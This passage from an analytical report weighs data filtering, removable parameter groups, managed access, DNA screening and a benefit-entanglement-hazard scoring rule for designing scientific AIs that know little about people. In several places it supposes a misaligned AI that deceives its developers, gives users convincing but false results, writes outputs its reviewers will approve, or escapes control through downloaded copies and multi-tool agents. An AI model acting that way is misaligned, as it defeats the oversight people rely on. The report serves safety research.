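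The likely reason is that the unfiltered model was unusually good at retroviruses. Its loss on them was 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 on the next-best family, so it typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of about 35% for retroviruses and 19% for the next-best family. In general, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. ESM-2 is worse at viral proteins than some other protein models, so it may never have learned much about influenza for filtering to remove.

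A small loss of ability can therefore mean that filtering failed, or that the model had little relevant ability to begin with. In the second case, a more capable design might still learn much more about those viruses from the same data. The average loss is also a poor guide to safety if it occurs mainly on viruses that biosecurity researchers worry about less. In the test of hidden amino acids, Maiwald and colleagues found most of the effect among human viruses that were not on their list of pathogens of concern.

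They also tested how much a designer gains by removing more data. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only the viruses that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by 0.161 nats, only about 1.6 times as much. So most of the effect came from the first 0.11% of the database. Because the narrow filters mainly affected the families they removed, the data tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues might also have narrow effects. That is reassuring for other research, but it means a filter offers little protection against a virus family its designer forgot.

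Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing at that point, so longer training might have made it larger. No test yet connects a change of 0.124 in rank correlation to a change in the risk of a biological attack.

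Filtering is also not a lasting safeguard in every setting. O'Brien and colleagues found it more durable in language models than safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues found that in open-weight protein models it does not hold against someone who has the removed data and modest computing power.

### Removing medicine from a language model

Medical writing contains more about people than virology does, because it describes patients, their symptoms and habits, and what doctors tell them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping the rest of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, not because they wanted a model ignorant of people.

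O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few sentences of medicine. For example, an article on farming might mention which infections people catch from raw vegetables. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete the article or keep the medical sentence.

Labelling individual words is harder than labelling documents, since a word's meaning depends on its context. "Virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford first used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and had another AI model pick out the features that responded to medical text. Words that strongly activated at least two of these features counted as medical, and so did neighbouring words that activated one of them. This let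 them label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just "catheter". They used these labels to train a smaller classifier that takes less compute to run, which then labelled the full training set.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing the medical words. In one, the model could still read the words but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them, so the model never saw them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text and with models trained on text from which whole documents had been removed.

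The "compute slowdown" measured the loss of medical knowledge. It compared the computing power used to train a filtered model with the computing power needed to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. If the unfiltered model needed only a tenth as much, the slowdown was tenfold.

For the largest model, replacing medical words with blanks produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power would have been about as good at medical text. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30 times. The exact size of the larger figure is uncertain because it presumably comes from extending the trend well beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained, which covered roughly a hundredfold range of computing power. As with viral proteins, filtering had more effect on larger models.

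The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. When asked common health questions, they often gave fluent but useless answers, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtering by token slightly lowered scores in biology, which borders on medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also varied how strict the filters were, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed performance in biology less than filtering documents did.

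How much the slight loss in biology matters would depend on which field is removed. A model trained without psychiatry would probably lose some neuropharmacology, because the two fields share drugs, patients and vocabulary, but it should lose very little about industrial enzymes. Rathi and Radford's results suggest this pattern, but they tested only one domain and one set of neighbours.

Their definition of medicine also shows how much a filter's effect depends on how the designer defines the field. Their medical exam questions included some on virology, along with anatomy and clinical knowledge. A filter based on this definition would remove some of the material ranked most hazardous and some of the material ranked most entangled, as well as a great deal that is neither.

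A model with no knowledge of a subject might also be harder to control when the subject comes up. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks in place of medical words learned this well, and refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

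Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded because it only had to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. They also found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation. A designer who removed both psychiatry and virology might therefore have trouble giving the model different rules for each.

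### One training run, two models

Filtering gives everyone the same restricted model. A vaccine developer who needs virology would have to use another model, and training one from scratch is expensive. A related method keeps the hazardous knowledge but confines it to a part of the model that the developers can remove.

A model's knowledge normally spreads across its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the newer method, the developers choose a small group of parameters in advance. They steer what the model learns from virology data into that group, while what it learns from other data goes mostly into the remaining parameters. After training, they can delete the virology group and keep the rest.

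Maiwald and colleagues describe this as an advantage over filtering, because a single training run can yield both a complete model, which could go to trusted users, and a reduced one for everybody else. They cite Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026). Roland and colleagues tested language models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters and found, as the filtering studies did, that the method removes more ability in the restricted domain from larger models.

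The method may also work better than filtering when labels are wrong. When a filter misses a virology document, the model learns from it like any other. But if a model already has a place for virology, it may store what it learns from an unlabelled virology document there too. Rathi and Radford say the method could do this in principle. This would be valuable because they found that filtering is very sensitive to labelling mistakes. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and when they added more errors at random, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

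The method almost removes the need for a designer worried about misuse to choose between teaching virology and withholding it. The designer instead decides who gets the version with virology and who gets the version without it.

Removing a field after training would do less for a designer worried about misalignment. To produce a version without psychiatry, the developers would first have to train a complete model that had learned it. That model would exist inside the company, supervised by the same people a misaligned AI might try to deceive. A model trained on filtered data would never have had the knowledge.

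### Why knowledge of people is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with filtering biology seemed to conflict with other studies, in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can get only from a small number of documents. In their view, it works less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which do not depend on particular facts. They did not test this hypothesis on knowledge of people.

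A classifier could probably recognise some knowledge of people about as well as it recognises medicine, because the findings of clinical psychology, the techniques of talking therapy and the results of experiments on persuasion appear mostly in specialised books and papers. The same may be true of writing about how developers test and monitor AIs, which would help a misaligned AI to avoid detection. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering out such writing, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic have proposed something similar, but neither team tested this.

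A model could learn much of the rest from almost anything people write. For example, it can learn that people dislike admitting mistakes, or that they trust a confident tone, from novels, product reviews, internet forum arguments and scientific papers, without needing a psychology textbook.

A model can learn from even scattered traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, picked up some basic French although it was trained on English documents. A few of those documents contained short French phrases, such as a quotation in the middle of an English sentence. A filter that removed every French document would have missed these phrases. Filtering by token could catch them, because a French phrase is easy to tell from the English around it. But there is no such boundary between the part of a sentence that describes an enzyme and the part that reflects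 how its author thinks.

Suppose a designer used a token filter to remove traces of human minds from a paper about enzymes. The filter might remove the acknowledgements, the hedges, and remarks such as "surprisingly" or "we were unable to explain". The remaining text would still reveal which experiments the authors considered worth doing and the order in which they thought a reader would want to hear about them. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter filter can make up for a poor classifier, but it would not help much here. It works when the unwanted material is a minority of the text, so that a large model can still learn from the rest. If nearly every sentence carries some trace of its author, a filter strict enough to remove those traces would leave almost no text to learn from.

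It would also be hard to tell whether the filter had worked. Maiwald and colleagues could hold back some viral proteins and some other proteins, and measure the loss on each. Human authorship has no obvious comparison group, because all ordinary text has authors. Researchers would have to measure abilities instead, such as how well the model predicts people's choices or persuades them to change their minds. A low score might mean that the model knew little about people, or only that it was bad at conversation, just as ESM-2's small loss on influenza may mean only that it was never good at influenza.

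MIRI's idea of translating papers into bare facts avoids part of this difficulty because it rewrites text instead of deleting pieces of it. Training on sequences and measurements avoids more of the difficulty. Evo 2's developers, for example, had no prose to clean and could concentrate on excluding viral sequences.

When an AI learns from text, leaving out a field is easier for a designer who fears misuse than for one who fears misalignment. The first can search for documents about dangerous viruses and remove them, and O'Brien and colleagues found that even a crude search removed less than a tenth of the training data. The second can remove psychiatry in much the same way, but the remaining papers on enzymes, soil bacteria and tomato roots were all written by people for other people, so the AI could still learn about human minds from them.

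## Controlling who may use the model

A designer who fears misuse can leave hazardous knowledge such as virology in the model if only trustworthy people can use it. Vetting users protects much less against misalignment, because a misaligned AI has its own aims no matter who uses it.

Suppose 10,000 people want to use a model and 10 of them intend harm. If vetting turns away eight of the 10, it cuts the number of likely attacks by roughly 80%. But if the model is misaligned and gives its users convincing but false results, vetting still leaves the honest users exposed to those results, along with the developers, who work with the model every day.

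Vetting users might help a little against misalignment, because it gives the AI fewer people to manipulate and experts may notice errors that other users would miss. But a misaligned AI may need to persuade only one person, who could be an employee of the company that built it. Biosecurity researchers propose vetting to prevent misuse, so the claim that it is weak against misalignment is an inference from how the two risks are defined.

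If the inference is right, the choice between virology and psychiatry becomes easier. Because virology reveals so little about people, a designer worried about both risks could teach the AI virology, leave psychiatry out of the training data, and restrict who may use the model. This would work less well for research on incapacitating drugs, because vetting users would reduce the weapons risk but the AI would still learn about human minds.

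### How managed access works

Managed access means giving a model or dataset only to vetted users, with more checks as the risk rises. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a version developed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that tries to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes.

The developer first rates the tool by judging how far it could help with any of the misuses that Carter and Butchello list for eight types of biological tool. The rating can also rise if the tool learned from new experimental data instead of public data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. A restricted scientific AI meant to reason about biology in general would have at least the last of these features.

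These ratings are rough. A proper assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need, but many developers lack both the expertise and the money for one.

The developer then decides how much of the model to hand over. People who download a model's code and parameters can run it, change it and pass it on without anyone knowing. They can also remove its built-in safeguards. People who use the model through an application programming interface (API) send requests to a computer the developer controls and receive only the answers. Carter and Butchello therefore require API users to pass only the checks that apply to downloading a model one risk level lower.

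| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that redesigns one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
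| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new functional data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A legitimate user must have a connection to an institution or group with a genuine interest in biological tools. The developer may be able to confirm this with an automated check of the user's email address and a look at the institution's website. If users also need a reason for access, the developer would confirm their identity with a video call or a government document, and look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. Before letting someone download a level 4 model, the developer would also check the project plans, for example by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague of the applicant.

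Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on the ones used by companies that make DNA to order. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for more than the framework does, including signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. They ship physical material, while most biological AI tools supply only information.

After the developer grants access, whoever hosts the model can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and flag requests for designs related to high-risk pathogens. The host might then question the user or refuse the request, and a few of the people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested involving the police in some cases. Many of these methods still need development, and none of them works on a downloaded copy. If users can download the model, the developer has to rely mostly on a licence that forbids them to share it.

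Parts of this system already exist. Anyone can use a version of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 over the internet, but only people with academic or other noncommercial affiliations can download its parameters. Both safety and commercial interests influenced arrangements like this one.

### Taking the code to the data

A designer can also control access to the training data. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, where researchers send in code to run on the data instead of downloading them to their own computers, as they normally would.

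The operator first sorts the data by hazard and stores only what a project needs, if possible as summaries instead of raw sequences. Researchers and their institutions sign an agreement that limits them to projects in the public interest. Their code runs on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections, and some environments keep a public log of every job. A reviewer examines the results before they leave the environment. In medical research, the reviewer looks for details that could identify a patient, and here would also look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions.

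Health researchers already work this way on a large scale. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States let approved scientists study health records without taking copies. Neither was built for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

If researchers trained an AI on highly hazardous data, its parameters would have to be locked up with the data. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data, so exporting the model could defeat the purpose of locking up the data.

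Bloomfield and colleagues reserve these environments for their two highest data tiers, BDL-3 and BDL-4. For BDL-1 they suggest lighter measures, such as access logs and limits on how much data a user can take at once, and for BDL-2 they would add stricter identity checks and physical security keys. Some of the methods they list for the top tiers are not ready. For example, they warn that it may be impossible to reliably hide sensitive data from the people working on it.

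A trusted research environment might also offer some protection against misalignment, although Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose it for this purpose. An AI has fewer ways to affect the world if it runs on an isolated machine and someone must approve its outputs. However, the reviewers would be looking for hazardous biology, not for attempts to influence them. An AI that understood the reviewers could write results they would be likely to approve, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant described. The environment would therefore protect better against misalignment if the AI knew little about people.

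### Vetted access in 2026

The leading developers of language models now vet some of their biology users. Anthropic was doing this by hand in May 2025, and said it exempted some users from its biology filters after examining their organisation's legitimacy and information security.

The filters became much broader with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched this model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help a malicious person. Classifiers examine requests and answers, and when one detects restricted biology, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

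This caught many harmless questions about symptoms and test results. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in the company's tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists its more powerful Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company provides this newer model only to vetted organisations. Life scientists can apply to use its advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

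OpenAI has two levels of access for biologists. Vetted organisations can use its main models for biology under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. OpenAI also pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defences against biological threats, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

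The terms for the main models cover the organisation as well as the individual scientist. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and may use the models only for research OpenAI has approved. The organisation must have a way to report misconduct, review who has access, and name someone to watch for threats from its own staff. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

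The rules about staff address a weakness of vetting. Identity checks would not stop a disgruntled virologist like the one mentioned earlier, who would have a real institution, publications and probably a grant. But a colleague who reviewed the laboratory's requests might notice something wrong.

These programmes also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

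Anthropic and OpenAI control access to general-purpose models that know a great deal about people, not to restricted scientific AIs. Their programmes suggest that a developer can teach an AI hazardous biology and still offer it to scientists, but they provide no evidence about misalignment.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Safeguards are much rarer among biological AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any. That figure comes from a 2025 announcement by the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which gives slightly different numbers. It reports that "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models had safeguards such as data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals or access controls, and that the most capable models tended to have more.

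Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, replaces this count with a larger one that covers 1,196 models released since September 2024.

| Group | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The overall figure of 3.2% represents about 38 models, more than half of which are general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2. Only about 17 of the specialised biological models have a documented safeguard. Around a third of these were trained on filtered data, and hardly any screen requests or answers during use. Only 3.8% of all the models are available solely through an API, the arrangement that makes oversight easiest.

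Most biological models pose little risk, so the 97% figure does not mean that 97% of them are dangerous. Carter and Butchello would leave models at the lowest risk level completely open. Epoch AI relied on AI to extract most of the information from published papers, so it could have missed safeguards that developers never described. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards work. The earlier finding that most of the tools rated red are fully open-source is more troubling.

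The difference between the two kinds of model probably has a lot to do with who makes them. A handful of companies build the leading language models, and they have lawyers, security staff and paying customers whose identities they can check. Universities produce most biological models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that there are many of these research groups, spread across several jurisdictions, so rules designed for a few large companies may not suit them.

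### An AI that cannot judge intent

A restricted scientific AI would need outside checks more than an ordinary language model does. An ordinary model can decide whether to answer a question about a virus based on both the subject and the person asking. It may detect that the questions do not fit the user's stated job, or that the user seems angry. This requires some understanding of people, which the designer of a restricted AI has tried to leave out.

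An AI that knew nothing about people could still recognise a hazardous subject, such as a protein from a dangerous family of viruses. But a vaccine developer and an attacker might both be interested in that protein, and the AI would have no means of telling them apart, so it could only refuse both or help both. If it accepted only protein sequences as input, it would have no conversation to judge.

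This drawback is an inference, and it may be smaller than it seems, because even today's models, which know a lot about people, are only partly able to judge intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that users can get around many current safeguards by misrepresenting their purpose. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that ordinary research can look dangerous. For example, the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

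The developers would have to replace that ability with checks on the users, on the AI's outputs, and on orders for DNA. An attacker who gets a dangerous design from an AI still has to make it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, many of these companies voluntarily screen orders for toxins and pathogenic proteins. This screening works no matter which AI produced the design, even if nobody vetted the AI's user.

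The screening is voluntary, so a customer might find a company that does not do it. Rosetta Commons, which supports scientists who develop protein-design software, also notes that AI can produce altered versions of a dangerous protein that standard screening software misses. In laboratory tests, some of these altered proteins still worked, but the enzymes among them did not. Yassif, who has worked on biosecurity with NTI, describes two possible improvements: a new screening method and a standard label that tells DNA companies what an AI-designed sequence is supposed to do.

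Several imperfect checks can be much stronger than one. Suppose the check on users misses 20% of attackers, the check on outputs misses 50%, and DNA screening misses 30%. If the checks fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

But the checks may not fail independently. A virologist with real credentials would always pass the first one, which raises the chance to 15%. A DNA company might also trust that virologist more than other customers, which would raise the chance further.

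Alternatively, a separate language model could judge the users. Anthropic's classifiers are already separate from the model they protect. Only the judge would need to know about people, and it could be too weak to be dangerous by itself. The designer would have to stop the scientific AI from learning about people through the judge's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about AI agents that combine several tools, and such agents would make the two models harder to keep separate.

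### Open science and smaller laboratories

Many scientists object that restricting models and data goes against the way science works. Researchers check one another's results by rerunning the code on the same data, and they build new models from old ones. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an existing model. Most journals and many funders also require data and tools to be openly available, so scientists who restrict a model may find it harder to publish.

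Carter and Butchello reply that restrictions should apply only to the riskier tools, and that developers should accept peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for access. They also distinguish openness from accessibility. A biologist who can't write code or afford powerful computers may get nothing from a free download but could use the same model through a well-designed API.

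Restricting a little data could allow more models to stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could worry less about releasing a model if attackers could not get the functional data needed to make it dangerous.

The objection that access controls burden small laboratories and poorer countries is harder to answer. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have no well-known employer, few publications and no large grant, and so could look less legitimate than a malicious employee of a famous university. Rosetta Commons reports a related worry that badly designed safeguards could hold back researchers who depend on free software to study and counter disease.

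Small laboratories would also struggle to vet other people. Checking users takes staff time, hosting a model costs money, and licences require lawyers. An academic group might vet its users carefully for two years and then lose the only person who knew how to do it.

Carter and Butchello suggest that funders pay for shared platforms that would host models and check users for many laboratories. They also record advice to offer free or cheap access and to have people, not only automated systems, assess unusual applicants. If the US government owned a shared platform, some foreign scientists might be unable to join. One person they interviewed said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests.

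Slow decisions about access can do as much harm as refusals. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that some scientists consider their decisions arbitrary. For pathogen data, they propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to an independent body. They would also apply the rules to private companies, since many earlier US rules covered only scientists with government funding.

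### Would access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Speed is especially important in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the proposed data tiers to the early months of 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the early findings to choose vaccine candidates. This work was under way before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

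Much of that laboratory work produced functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues would put in BDL-3 or BDL-4. The post supports their proposed exemption for significant outbreaks but argues that it would be hardest to apply at the start of a pandemic, when it would matter most. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to judge the outbreak significant before anyone knew how far it would spread, and the panel might not have met by then.

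The genome alone might have caused less difficulty, because plain viral sequences belong to BDL-1, where the proposed controls are fairly light. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. The functional data are the main problem. Some reviews at the National Institutes of Health have taken months, and a review that long would have outlasted the period between the first genome and the declaration of a pandemic.

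One solution would be to let the restrictions lapse automatically when a health agency reports an unfamiliar virus spreading among people. A panel could restore them later. This would avoid the delay, but nobody could take back data that scientists had released during a false alarm. The post recommends a fast exemption that does not depend on bureaucratic deliberation, but it does not specify what should trigger it.

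### Copies that nobody can recall

Managed access can protect a model only while its developer controls every copy. Carter and Butchello warn that once a developer openly releases a model's code, data and parameters, some version of it will probably always be available. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open parameters, and 46% have open training data. A skilled user with enough computing power might use that data to rebuild a similar model.

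Vetting by one company also loses much of its value when another developer releases an equally capable model. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether language models refuse hazardous biology requests, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models lag behind the best closed ones by four months. If this gap also holds for biology, a company that restricts its newest model may gain only a few months in which to prepare defences.

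Yassif accepts that trying to remove infectious-disease data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. She would protect future data instead. Most of the data needed to train the next generation of biological models does not exist yet, so the people who produce it can still decide who gets it. Restricting new data would do nothing about models that are already public, but it could limit what people add to them.

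Vetting users does little to prevent harm from misalignment, but keeping control of copies helps. A developer who discovers that a hosted AI is misaligned can switch it off, but cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Someone who downloads a scientific AI that has never learned about people could also undo that restriction by training it further on ordinary human writing, perhaps only to make it easier to talk to. This would give it the human model that its designer had avoided. The same could happen through an API that lets users train the AI on their own data, so the developer would need to check that data.

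## Choosing fields when both risks count

Filtering data and vetting users change how much risk a field brings, but a designer still has to decide whether the field is worth the risk that remains. One simple method is to score each field for its benefit (b), its entanglement (e) and its hazard (h), and to include it if:

b − αe − βh > 0

The designer puts weight α on misalignment and weight β on misuse. Each weight sets how much that risk counts against benefit. If α is 1, one point of entanglement cancels one point of benefit, and if α is 0.1, it takes ten points of entanglement. The scores below are invented to show how the rule behaves.

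### Four fields and three sets of weights

| Field | b | e | h | Result if α = 1, β = 0.1 | Result if α = 0.1, β = 1 | Result if α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 6 | 1 | 8 | 4.2 | −2.1 | −3 |
| Industrial enzymes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Neuropharmacology | 6 | 6 | 4 | −0.4 | 1.4 | −4 |
| Psychiatry | 5 | 9 | 1 | −4.1 | 3.1 | −5 |

A designer who worries mainly about misalignment (α = 1, β = 0.1) teaches virology and enzymes. One who worries mainly about misuse (α = 0.1, β = 1) teaches everything except virology. A designer who sets both weights at 1 teaches only enzymes and gives up 17 of the 21 available points of benefit.

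Results close to zero are unreliable because nobody can judge the benefit of a whole science to within half a point. Neuropharmacology, for example, misses the first designer's list by 0.4 points, so raising its benefit from 6 to 6.5 would put it on the list.

The size of the weights matters as well as the balance between them. If both weights rise equally from zero, psychiatry drops out when they reach 0.5, neuropharmacology at 0.6, virology at about 0.67 and enzymes at 2. A designer who set both at 0.4 would teach all four fields.

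The rule also assumes that each field's benefit is independent of which other fields the AI learns, but some fields are worth more together. A vaccine developer needs both virology and immunology, so an AI that knew only one of them might be of little use.

### Including more without changing the weights

A designer who keeps both weights at 1 can still do better than teaching enzymes alone. One option is managed access. If vetting users and monitoring requests remove a share r of virology's hazard, its score becomes:

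6 − 1 − 8(1 − r)

This is above zero when r is more than 0.375, so virology can be readmitted if access controls remove more than 37.5% of its hazard. Access controls can't do the same for neuropharmacology, because even if they removed all of its hazard, its entanglement would cancel its entire benefit and leave a score of zero. Psychiatry would still score −4. These scores show why vetting users does little about misalignment, as noted earlier.

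The designer can also split the field. Suppose virology consists of a hazardous slice, with scores of 2, 0.5 and 7.5, and a remainder, with scores of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The slice scores −6, so the designer leaves it out. The remainder scores 3, more than enzymes, and keeps two-thirds of virology's benefit. The designer could add the slice later under managed access, but the controls would have to remove more than 80% of its hazard because its benefit is so small. Splitting the field depends on being able to find and remove the slice, which is easier with protein sequences than with prose.

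The designer could also start with fields that are low on both scales. Enzymes pass under all three sets of weights, and most of plant biology probably would too. Designers who disagree about the weights could therefore agree to build the same first model. Anyone who needs a vaccine or a treatment for depression would still have to choose later, but by then there might be better evidence about the weights.

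### When one model knows both pathogens and people

The rule so far treats the two risks as separate, but a misaligned AI would be more dangerous if it knew about both pathogens and people. If it knew only virology, it might know of a dangerous virus but have no idea how to get anybody to make it. Psychiatry alone might let it manipulate people, but it would have no biological weapon for them to make. Bengio and colleagues made part of this argument in 2025, writing that skills such as designing bioweapons would increase the damage a rogue AI could inflict.

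A third weight, γ, can represent this interaction. If B, E and H are the total benefit, entanglement and hazard of all the fields in one model, the model's score is:

B − αE − βH − γEH

The last term is zero if the model has no entanglement or no hazard, and it is largest when both are high. With all three weights at 0.1, some of the possible models score as follows:

| Fields in the model | B | E | H | Score |
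|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and enzymes | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7.1 |
| Enzymes and psychiatry | 9 | 10 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Virology and psychiatry | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| All four | 21 | 17 | 14 | −5.9 |

Without the interaction, the model with all four fields would score 17.9, and the designer would build it. The interaction lowers its score by 23.8 points, making it the worst of the four models. Of the 15 possible combinations of these fields, the pair of virology and enzymes scores highest.

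So a designer can no longer judge each field by itself. Adding psychiatry to a model trained only on enzymes raises the score by 2.1 points, but adding it to one trained on both enzymes and virology lowers the score by 5.2.

Splitting virology now helps even a designer with low weights, because removing the hazardous slice gives up 2 points of benefit but makes room for a field worth 5. The best single model without that slice contains enzymes, psychiatry and the rest of virology, and scores about 9.1.

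These totals probably overstate the risk of combining similar fields. Psychiatry and neuropharmacology cover some of the same facts about people, so adding 9 and 6 counts those facts twice. Nobody has measured γ, and the formula multiplies E by H only because that is a simple way to make each risk worsen the other.

### Separate models and the agents that connect them

If the problem is the combination of fields, the designer could train a separate model for each one. With the same scoring weights, the four models score 4.3 for virology, 3.7 for enzymes, 2.6 for neuropharmacology and 3.1 for psychiatry. Their total is 13.7, nearly twice the score of a single model trained on both virology and enzymes.

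Bengio and colleagues describe one way to make such specialists. A powerful general model without goals would generate training data for narrow models, which would inherit some of its ability to generalise but cover only the relevant sciences. But the general model would still exist, so the developers would have to trust it or keep it locked away.

The figure of 13.7 also leaves out what is lost by keeping the fields apart. A researcher looking for a drug against a viral brain infection would need both virology and neuropharmacology, and might get less help from two specialized models than from one trained on both fields.

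The advantage of separation disappears if a single agent can call all four models. The agent could get facts about a virus from one specialist and advice about people from another, and combine them. Under the formula, the whole system would have an entanglement of 17 and a hazard of 14, and would score −5.9, the same as one model trained on everything.

It could be worse than that, because the agent is likely to be a language model with its own knowledge of people. Suppose the designer builds only the virology and enzyme models, and the agent that operates them adds 10 points of entanglement and nothing else. Total entanglement rises from 2 to 12, and the score falls from 7.1 to −2.9. The agent would need to add almost 3 points of benefit to bring the score back up to zero.

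The Frontier Model Forum brief of July 2026 warns that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that are not readily apparent when evaluators test either one alone. Four specialists could therefore each pass a safety test and still form a dangerous system together. The brief expects agents to coordinate several tools throughout a project, from planning experiments to interpreting the results and improving the design, perhaps using automated laboratories that accept orders online.

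Most of the brief concerns malicious people, but it also covers loss of control. As agents do more of this work with less human involvement, harmful activity may become harder to notice or stop. The Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough alone when an agent uses those tools. It recommends coordinating safeguards across the agent, the tools and the computers that run them, with extra authorisation, logs and human review for the riskiest work. Monitoring would have to follow sequences of actions across several tools, because each request might look harmless on its own.

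Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language model agents can handle initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise needed to use them. They recommend testing whether agents can also use the tools to design things. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points to a growing body of work in which language models coordinate biological models for dual-use protein design.

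How much separation is worth depends on how likely it is to last. If q is the chance that an agent gains access to all four specialists, their expected score is:

13.7 − 19.6q

The 19.6 is the penalty for combining them. The four specialists beat the single model of virology and enzymes only if q is below about 34%. A company that hosts all four models and requires a person to approve every transfer between them might keep q below that. A developer who publishes them for anyone to download probably would not, since agents are built to connect tools.

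Safety guarantees for individual models may not carry over to combinations of models either. Bengio and colleagues proved their 2026 result for a single predictor and left for future work whether it holds when several predictors interact.

### What sets the weights

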